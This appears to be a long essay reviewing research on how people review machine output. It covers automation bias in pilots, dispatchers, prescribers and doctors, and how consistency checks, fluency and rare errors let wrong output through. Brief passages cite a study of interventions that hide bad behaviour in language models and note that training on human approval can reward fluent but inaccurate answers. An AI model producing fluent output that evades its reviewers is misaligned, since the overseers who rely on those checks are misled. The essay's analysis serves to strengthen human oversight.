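The pilots who did better had not necessarily checked more. Of the ten who could ask for a route, nine went north but only three looked at the winds. They could see the total time and fuel for the computer's route, which was enough to show that it compared well with the original. However, the researchers say the program searched for the shortest route, and the two detours were almost equally long, so it seems to have been luck that its route also had a tailwind. If the winds had been reversed, most of these pilots would not have seen the map showing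 why another direction was better.

On the difficult Cheyenne flight, one sketcher chose a route all the way around the storms to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route. Removing the suggestions would therefore have replaced some mistakes with others. How serious each kind is depends on the job, and a few minutes' delay is much less serious than flying into a severe storm.

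On the last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the design had no clear effect. A single storm stood near Dallas. The northern detour was slightly quicker, but the storm was moving toward it. The southern detour used about 2% more fuel but kept the aircraft away from the storm. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as the computer suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues think the suggestion may have mattered less because there were fewer possible routes. A reviewer who can easily see all the options is less likely to overlook one because of a proposal. Pilots also disagreed about how much extra fuel the added safety was worth, and the researchers had no objective way to decide who was right.

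Smith and colleagues suggested that the computer could display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose between them. It could also withhold routes that ran too close to a developing storm, or warn the pilot about them. They had not tested these designs, and warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one that the computer had missed.

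### The repetition with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground and share responsibility for changes during the flight. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers to learn when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened their planning, and how the suggestions changed their thinking.

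*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), by Smith and colleagues, discusses the pilots and dispatchers together. They call a system brittle when it fails in circumstances that its designers did not foresee or chose to simplify, such as a storm that departs from its forecast. The usual protection is to leave the final decision to a person, but they concluded that this protection depends on when the computer makes its recommendation. A recommendation that comes early in the person's own work on the problem can influence how the person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives, so a poor one can lead to a poor decision.

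The effect on situation assessment is the more troubling of the two for anyone who relies on human review. A reviewer who misjudges one option may correct the mistake when a better one appears. But if the proposal has also shaped their idea of the problem, they will judge the better option against the wrong needs. Because the findings cover dispatchers as well as pilots, they are less likely to be peculiar to pilots. Both groups used the same tool, however, so the findings are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

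### Explaining an answer makes it more convincing

A pilot reviewing a finished route has to suppose, at least briefly, that he will fly it. Derek Koehler argued in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of psychological experiments, that supposing something is true is enough to make people more confident that it is. People who explain why a hypothesis might be true, or simply imagine that it is, later rate it as more likely, even without new evidence.

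Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Each group then tended to think the outcome it had imagined was more likely. Nobody had told the participants who would probably win, so they were not deferring to advice.

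Koehler suggests that people temporarily adopt the hypothesis as a point of view, which influences how they see the problem, how they interpret the evidence and what further information they look for. They then find it hard to return to a neutral position when asked how likely the hypothesis is. This account resembles selective accessibility, the disputed explanation of anchoring, but the rise in confidence does not depend on that theory being right.

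The flight-planning experiments did not measure confidence, so the claim that the same process affected the pilots is an inference. The parallel is closer when a reviewer must justify an output in writing. Suppose a bank requires its staff to record why they agreed with a machine's recommendation to refuse a loan. The rule is meant to make them think, but it directs their thinking towards reasons the machine could be right. If they also had to write the best case for granting the loan, they would at least have to consider the other possibility.

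### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants can involve people even more closely in arguing for a machine-generated view, because they suggest the next words while the user is still composing an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people online to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

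The assistant's side influenced what people wrote, according to 500 independent judges who read the posts. Some influence is expected, since accepting a suggested sentence puts its opinion into the text. But the participants' answers to a later survey about their own views had also shifted towards the assistant's side.

The question they were discussing has no correct answer, so the shift was not an error in the way that the eastern route was. A good argument can be a sound reason to change one's mind. But the shift complicates review, because the person who approves the finished text no longer judges it from the position they held before they began. If asked whether the post expresses their opinion, the writer may honestly say yes, even though the assistant helped to form that opinion. The survey came immediately after the writing, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted.

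In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. Some people read similar suggestions as ordinary text instead of receiving them while they wrote, and their attitudes shifted less. This suggests that the arguments alone do not account for the whole effect.

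## Why consistency is easier to check than correctness

A reviewer who has accepted a proposal's framing can still find mistakes within it. Contradictions are the easiest to find because both conflicting statements are on the page. To find an error that contradicts nothing else in the output, the reviewer needs information that the output may not contain, such as the source of a figure or the rule a calculation should follow. If it is missing, the reviewer has to work out what to look for, find it and understand it well enough to compare it with the output. It is tempting to reread the output instead and judge whether it sounds right.

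Omissions are harder still to detect, because they leave no statement that could contradict another. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, which ended with a category for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in that category. Others saw a version from which the researchers had removed several major causes, including ignition faults. It contained nothing false and looked as orderly as the full one. The removed causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

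### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished between a judgement's correspondence, meaning its agreement with the facts, and its coherence, meaning its logical consistency. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day is incoherent whatever the weather turns out to be. One who gives 70% and 30% is coherent but may still be badly wrong about rain.

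People can also use coherence or correspondence as a strategy. Early pilots relied on correspondence, judging their height by eye and navigating by railway tracks. Kathleen Mosier, whose work with Skitka introduced automation bias, argued that modern cockpits require pilots to rely mainly on coherence. They may see nothing useful through the window, so they check that the displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Because the instruments are very reliable, consistent readings are usually accurate.

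Failures of this kind of checking can be fatal. In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The crew had apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The two set-ups look very similar. Even without seeing the mountain, the crew could have found the mistake by comparing the setting with the active mode.

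Mosier's argument is a good defence of coherence checks, but it depends on where the information comes from. Several cockpit instruments measure the outside world separately, so their agreement is evidence that they are right. A language model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it. If the first figure is wrong, the rest of the report will tend to fit it, as the 25% increase did in the sales report. Agreement between the figures would be stronger evidence if the system had looked up each one separately.

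Researchers sometimes deliberately measure coherence separately from truth. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of how common interventions can hide bad behaviour in language models, includes the instructions for a model that grades answers for coherence from 0 to 100. Under these instructions, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, but only if it contains no hallucinations, a term that usually means invented facts. It is hard to see how the grader could apply both rules, since it receives only the question and the answer and has no evidence beyond what it learned in training.

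### Missing errors one knows enough to catch

Reviewers can have the right knowledge and still not use it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). People make the mistake even when researchers have warned them that some questions contain an error. Few would make it if the question named Richard Nixon, but they miss the error with Moses because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure.

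The illusion suggests that readers often accept a word if it fits its context. The dangerous errors for a reviewer are therefore those that fit the topic, such as the wrong drug from the right class or the wrong year from the right set of accounts.

Knowledge neglect is psychologists' term for the failure to use what one knows. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues showed people false statements, including one that described a sari as the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People rated such statements as truer when they had seen them before, even if they knew the correct answer.

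A common explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Reber and Schwarz found in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999) that people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the text stood out from the background. Ease is often a reasonable cue to truth in daily life, because familiar statements are more often true than unfamiliar ones, and people who write clearly about a subject often understand it. But language models write smoothly whether or not they have the facts right, so the cue is much less useful for judging their output.

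Confidence also depends on how well the evidence forms a story. Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder case in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was arranged witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the researchers swapped the two arrangements, 31% did.

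Tversky and Kahneman gave a statistical reason to distrust this kind of confidence. People feel surer of a prediction when the information behind it is consistent, but information is often consistent because it is redundant. For example, three reports that copy the same estimate agree, but they provide no more evidence than one report.

Most of these experiments used trivia or short texts, and the participants could not look anything up. The results help explain how a competent reviewer can miss an error, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in professional work.

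### What each check leaves behind

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Five of those are visibly inconsistent, and the other 15 are consistent but false. Assume for simplicity that reviewers never reject a correct output.

Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain errors, and five of those 20 are inconsistent. A reviewer who checks only for coherence catches four of the five, so 16 of the 96 outputs they approve (17%) contain errors. A second reviewer compares every output with the evidence and catches 16 of the 20 errors, so 4 of the 84 outputs they approve (5%) contain errors. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors their method could reveal, so the first is no more careless than the second.

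Being more careful would hardly help the first reviewer. Even if they caught all five inconsistent outputs, 15 of the remaining 95, or 16%, would still be wrong. All the right outputs pass a consistency check, but so do three-quarters of the wrong ones. Passing multiplies the odds that an output is right by only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, which raises them from 4:1 to about 5.3:1.

Now suppose a new version of the system writes more fluently but is no more accurate. It still gets 20 outputs wrong, but only one is visibly inconsistent. The first reviewer catches that one and approves the other 19.

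| System and check | Errors caught | Outputs approved | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, no check | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Old version, coherence check | 4 | 96 | 16 (17%) |
| Old version, check against evidence | 16 | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| More fluent version, coherence check | 1 | 99 | 19 (19%) |

An organisation that tracked only rejections would see them fall from four to one and might conclude that the system had improved, even though its approved outputs would contain more errors than before. The check against evidence might also become less effective, because some errors that used to be obvious would now take work to find.

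Fluency does no harm by itself. If the new version made only ten errors, none of them visible, 10% of its approved outputs would be wrong, a lower share than for the old version with a coherence check. But the coherence check would contribute nothing to that improvement, and counting rejections would not distinguish this version from the one with 20 errors. Training a system on human approval could widen the gap between fluency and accuracy if the people approving its answers check only for coherence.

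### Checking emissions figures against a table

Some errors are much easier to find than others, even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Each screen also listed the rules for a valid figure. For example, the figure had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage.

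The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without AI, so that they could control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Each participant checked ten tables. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group, and the researchers measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong.

| Error in the figure | What the reviewer had to do | Share of errors caught |
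|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | Compare the figure with the one in the table | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or scope | Check the row and column as well | About 77% |
| Breach of the rules for a valid figure | Understand the rules and apply them to the table | 31% |

Participants caught most errors that they could find by matching numbers and labels. But when a number was in a plausible place and broke a rule shown on the same screen, more than two-thirds accepted it. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so there is no sign that the errors made them pause.

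The 31% is not reliable as a general rate. Nobody saw more than seven wrong figures, so each percentage rests on very few tables, and this one may come from a single table about the airline JetBlue. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether some people would have picked the same wrong figure if they had searched the table themselves.

People who do not understand a rule can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, so trusting the machine too much cannot explain all the mistakes either. One table, from the technology company BlackBerry, came with a correct figure, but 79% of participants rejected it. Recognising it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

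The experiment also did not compare coherence checks with source checks. Participants had to use the table, because a statement containing a single figure has no other parts to contradict. The results show that a source check can be superficial too. A reviewer can find the number in the document, see that the labels look right and stop before asking whether it is the right kind of number.

#### Corrections, bonuses and attitudes

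Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and accepted more wrong ones, which the abstract presents as a main finding. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ between the groups in a statistical model that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent.

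In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have moved people's threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Having to find the correct value may also have led some people to realise that the suggested one was right. The abstract of the journal version by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reports the fewer corrections and the accepted errors but does not mention that accuracy did not fall.

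The accepted errors still matter if they do more harm than needless corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that reviewers don't create extra work for themselves by rejecting a figure.

The other changes to the task made little difference. Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, for being among the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but money also cannot help people apply a rule they do not understand. Seeing three wrong figures at the start instead of three right ones had no clear effect on later judgements, although the researchers had expected first impressions to last.

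Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall.

The mix of figures favoured the sceptics because four of the seven were wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. If a system were right 95% of the time, most of a sceptical reviewer's extra rejections could easily be of correct answers. Scepticism is more useful when the machine is wrong more often, so the result does not mean that organisations should generally choose reviewers who dislike AI.

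### The number of steps in a check

Reviewers miss some errors because checking for them takes several steps, and a reviewer can stop too early at any step. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) describes verification complexity as the number of steps needed to check an output, including acquiring, transforming and interpreting information. Checking a warning light against a gauge may take one glance, but to check a diagnosis, a doctor may have to find the test results, relate them to the patient's history and consider what else could explain them.

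In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments in which people made errors while using automated aids that they could have checked. Of the 890 papers they identified, 40 met their criteria. They found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people were doing several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify.

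This pattern comes from very different studies, few of which reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. Tasks that are complex to verify may also differ from simple ones in other ways, such as how much expertise they require. A better test would vary the complexity of verification within the same task.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested whether case complexity affected automation bias in 120 medical students and found no effect. The students prescribed medicines for invented patients, using software that could warn them about dangerous prescriptions. Simple cases listed three medicines, while complex ones listed eight and gave more information about the patient. One medicine in each case was unsafe for that patient. When the software failed to warn about it, 79% of students missed the problem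 in simple cases and 75% in complex ones. Without any warning software, the figures were 46% and 48%.

The missing warning clearly made a difference, but the amount of material did not, possibly because the complex cases required more checks without making each check much longer. For each medicine, the student still had to open its entry in a drug reference and compare it with the patient's details. If bias depends on the number of steps needed to check a single claim, adding claims may not be a good test of it.

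*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that opening the reference did not always help. Among students working without warning software, 35% missed the unsafe medicine despite opening the entry that would have revealed the problem. Among those given incorrect warnings, 46% did. Studies of aviation have found similar cases, which researchers describe as looking but not seeing. The results from students without the software show that people can fail to connect a document with the case in front of them even when no machine has influenced them.

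Lyell and Coiera suggested that reducing mental workload might reduce automation bias. But in another analysis of the prescribing experiment, students who missed unsafe medicines had experienced a lower workload than those who caught them. This doesn't show that easier tasks cause errors, because careful checking adds to workload. It does suggest that some students missed the problem because they did too little, rather than because they had too much to do.

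### When an answer is easier to check than to find

Some answers take much less work to verify than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can take a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. A school timetable may take days to build, but a simple program can immediately confirm that no teacher is assigned to two rooms at the same time.

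In these cases, an answer is correct if it is consistent with the question. The numbers 83 and 97 are right because their product is 8,051, and no outside fact could make them wrong. The figures in the sales report, however, could all agree with one another and still not match the accounts.

A small change to a claim can make it much harder to check. A reviewer can confirm that a contract contains a penalty clause by reading the page where it appears, but must read the whole contract to confirm that it contains none. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route is shorter than 1,000 miles than to check that no shorter route exists. The pilots who received a computer's route could see that it avoided the forecast turbulence, but they could not tell from the route alone whether there was a better option.

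Formal proofs are perhaps the clearest case in which a machine can do most of the checking. People reading an ordinary mathematical proof may overlook a gap if the argument reads well. In a formal proof, every step is written in a precise language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds. Finding the proof may take years, but the program can often check it in minutes.

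The proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and the two can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers, for example, start at 0, and subtraction within them stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although a reader thinking of ordinary subtraction would expect −1.

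A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. There are no even prime numbers greater than 2, so in formal logic any claim about all of them is true, even a contradictory one. A machine could produce a flawless proof of such a claim, and the proof checker would accept it. If an error made a longer theorem's conditions impossible to meet, a mathematician might not notice.

Formal proof still saves the reviewer a lot of work, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands. But the meaning of the statement depends on the definitions it uses. If these come from a widely used library, many mathematicians have already had reason to examine them. If the machine has written its own, the reviewer has to read those too, and could miss a wrong definition with a familiar name, much as people miss the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on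 the ark.

Most professional work has no equivalent of the formal statement. Nobody can write down in advance everything that would make a diagnosis or a legal memo correct, so a program cannot test the whole output against it. Parts of the work can still be made easier to check. For example, a memo that gives the page behind each quotation lets a reviewer confirm the quotations quickly. The reviewer would still have to search elsewhere to find out whether the memo left out a case that supports the opposite conclusion.

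## How often reviewers accept wrong output, and under what conditions

Measured rates of accepting wrong output range from 7% to almost 80%, largely because researchers count different things. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. The highest figures, from the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, cover only cases where the software failed to flag a danger. Readers need to know how often the machine was wrong, and how often people would have made the same mistake without it, to interpret such a rate.

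### The first experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who operated a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. All eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had the aid, which announced events and gave instructions.

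According to Skitka's report to NASA, each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

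Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this well, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also don't seem to have gained much by neglecting the gauges, since their tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided students and they found the task just as difficult.

Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to 88.7 on average and the unaided students to 83.7. The published abstract describes the unaided students as outperforming the aided ones, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

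The students had only ten minutes of practice, so they may not have behaved like trained crews. But Mosier, Skitka and Susan Heers also observed automation errors among professional pilots in simulated flights. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking reviewers whether they checked an output may therefore not reveal what they looked at.

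In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events (omission errors) and follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is a partial exception to the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

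### Faulty warnings about medicines

In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues gave each medical student nine cases: three without warning software, three with correct warnings and three with faulty software. The faulty software missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

| Warning software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
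| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

Students rarely withheld the safe medicine without a false warning, so the warning probably caused most of those errors.

The design may have exaggerated the effect of a missing warning. Whenever the software missed a danger, it also gave a false warning about another medicine for the same patient. A student who acted on that warning may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the false warning from the effect of the missing one.

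Lyell and colleagues also interrupted students during some cases and asked them to calculate a dose. The interruptions, like the complexity of the cases, did not significantly affect either kind of error. But the students had plenty of time to resume, and the half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen, so the result may not apply to a busy ward.

Students with faulty software missed 77.8% of dangerous prescriptions, compared with 49.1% without software. Lyell and colleagues describe this as 28.7% more, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase was 58%.

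Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted in *Automation bias*, a review of studies from several fields, that most research found that clinical decision aids improved overall performance, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors these aids could introduce. Research on such aids is often quoted as finding that 6–11% of consultations turned a right judgement into a wrong one, and that wrong advice increased wrong decisions by 26%. The 6–11% is a share of all consultations, not just those with wrong advice, so it depends on how often the advice was wrong. If the 26% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 10% to 12.6% or from 50% to 63%.

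### When an imperfect aid still helps

An aid can cause new mistakes and still improve performance overall. Suppose that right output improves performance by an amount g and wrong output worsens it by h. The help and harm cancel out when

share of wrong outputs = g ÷ (g + h)

Like the flight and prescribing experiments, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides figures for this calculation. In this radiography study, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong outputs at which each aid would stop helping.

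| Task | Gain from right output | Loss from wrong output | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 12.7 points | 51.6 points | 20% |
| Prescribing | 0.52 fewer errors per patient | 0.77 more errors per patient | 40% |
| Radiography, all participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% |
| Radiography, students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% |

The flight aid failed on 12% of events, so it improved the overall result even though people often followed its mistakes.

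The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the prescribing experiment, withholding a useful medicine counts the same as giving a potentially lethal one. The calculation also assumes people would behave the same way at any error rate, although they might check an unreliable aid more carefully. A hospital therefore cannot use the break-even shares to determine how accurate its software needs to be.

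### Doctors who received planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model on 44 doctors in Pakistan, in a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

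The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in.

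Doctors who received advice containing the planted errors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for the average score and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases would be about 28 points, twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

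The overall difference depends heavily on the number of planted errors. If only 5% of the recommendations were wrong and each did the same damage, the average score would fall by about 1.4 points instead of 14. Even a drop of 1.4 points could be unacceptable if those cases involved serious illnesses.

The trial also cannot show whether the doctors would have scored above or below 73.3% without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to its advice.

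*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included a group without a language model, which the trial in Pakistan lacked. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these were different doctors from those in the Pakistan trial, so their results cannot replace its missing comparison group.

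*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which made the system seem credible, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%. Each group's gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

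### Medical students and teachers

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI and its limitations, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 (29% of those whose accuracy changed) and stayed the same for the other 94.

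The study had no group that reconsidered the case without AI, so some students might have changed their rankings anyway. Hayden and colleagues also conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence, because students whose accuracy rose and those whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. But a student who had changed an answer because of the AI could truthfully call it influential without knowing whether the new answer was better.

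A larger experiment tested whether people correct a mistake less often when they think a machine made it (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*). It showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The exercise deserved either 8 or 2. A list marked each of its five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

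When the fair grade was 8, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points under the colleague's name and 1.59 under the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and other factors gave a difference of 0.30 points, the basis for the reported 22% increase. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), but a combined analysis also indicated that the label mattered more when the proposed grade was too harsh.

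The label changed the result less than the 22% might suggest. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. The averages under both labels ranged from about 1.4 to 1.9, so many teachers were still well short of the fair grade even with the answers marked for them. Some may have had their own reasons, such as giving credit for effort. No group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so the experiment cannot show how much the 5 itself influenced the teachers.

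Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grade partly because harshness made the system seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and answered the questions about ability only after grading the exercise.

### Errors in ordinary practice

Studies of naturally occurring errors avoid the artificial error rates of these experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of computerised heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The acceptance rate is well below the rates at which participants followed wrong advice in the flight and prescribing experiments, though the tasks differ too much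 for a direct comparison.

Researchers have also looked for signs that doctors copy a chatbot's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose consultations the chatbot had assisted from those of other doctors. This is evidence against widespread copying, but the notes as a whole could still have looked much the same if a few doctors had accepted a few wrong diagnoses.

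### Why people check a reliable machine less

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that scrutiny falls mainly because other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. A pilot has to keep flying the aircraft, for example, while a warning system may need no action for hours. They found this complacency among experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

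Reviewers may also underestimate the number of errors because they never learn about the ones they miss. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors. The reviewer sees four errors in 100 outputs, so the machine appears to be 96% accurate. If the reviewer then checks less and catches only 20% of the errors, the machine appears to be 98% accurate, and the reviewer has even less apparent reason to check it.

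This cannot explain every case, since the students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed its wrong instructions.

Rare errors are harder to catch even when no machine is giving advice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

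Signal detection theory shows why some of this decline can be reasonable. The evidence of an error has to be stronger when errors are rare, because an apparent error is then more likely to be a false alarm. The best threshold is

required strength of evidence = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of an accepted error)

If 1% of outputs are wrong, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the reviewer should reject an output only on strong evidence. That evidence must be at least 99 times more likely to appear when an output is wrong than when it is right.

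The next table applies this rule to a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the evidence follows the usual normal curves.

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in every row. At an error rate of 1%, however, rejecting more outputs would not be worthwhile because too many of them would be right. If accepting an error were 99 times as bad as rejecting a right output, the best threshold would be the same as in the top row, and the reviewer would catch 84% of the errors and reject 16% of the right outputs.

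A more accurate machine can therefore reduce the number of accepted errors even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the table, reviewers accept about 5.4 errors per 100 outputs when 10% of outputs are wrong, but only 0.9 when 1% are. But reviewers also contribute much less when the machine is more accurate, and an organisation should not expect them to catch the same share of errors as before.

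Trials that plant errors contain more of them than reviewers would see at work. Participants who notice frequent mistakes may become more alert than usual, so a trial could underestimate how often reviewers accept a wrong output in practice. But the extra errors exaggerate the harm across all cases.

### When less checking is sensible

A check is worth doing if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

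share of wrong outputs × share of errors the check catches × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an accepted error takes five hours to repair. The check saves time if more than about 4% of outputs are wrong. At 1%, the reviewer would do better to skip it. But if an error would be as bad as losing 100 hours of work, checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.25%.

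Accepting output without checking it is sometimes reasonable, so it should not always be counted as automation bias. Someone who accepts a spelling correction without opening a dictionary is probably using their time well, but a doctor should check a recommendation for a potentially lethal drug because an error could do far more harm.

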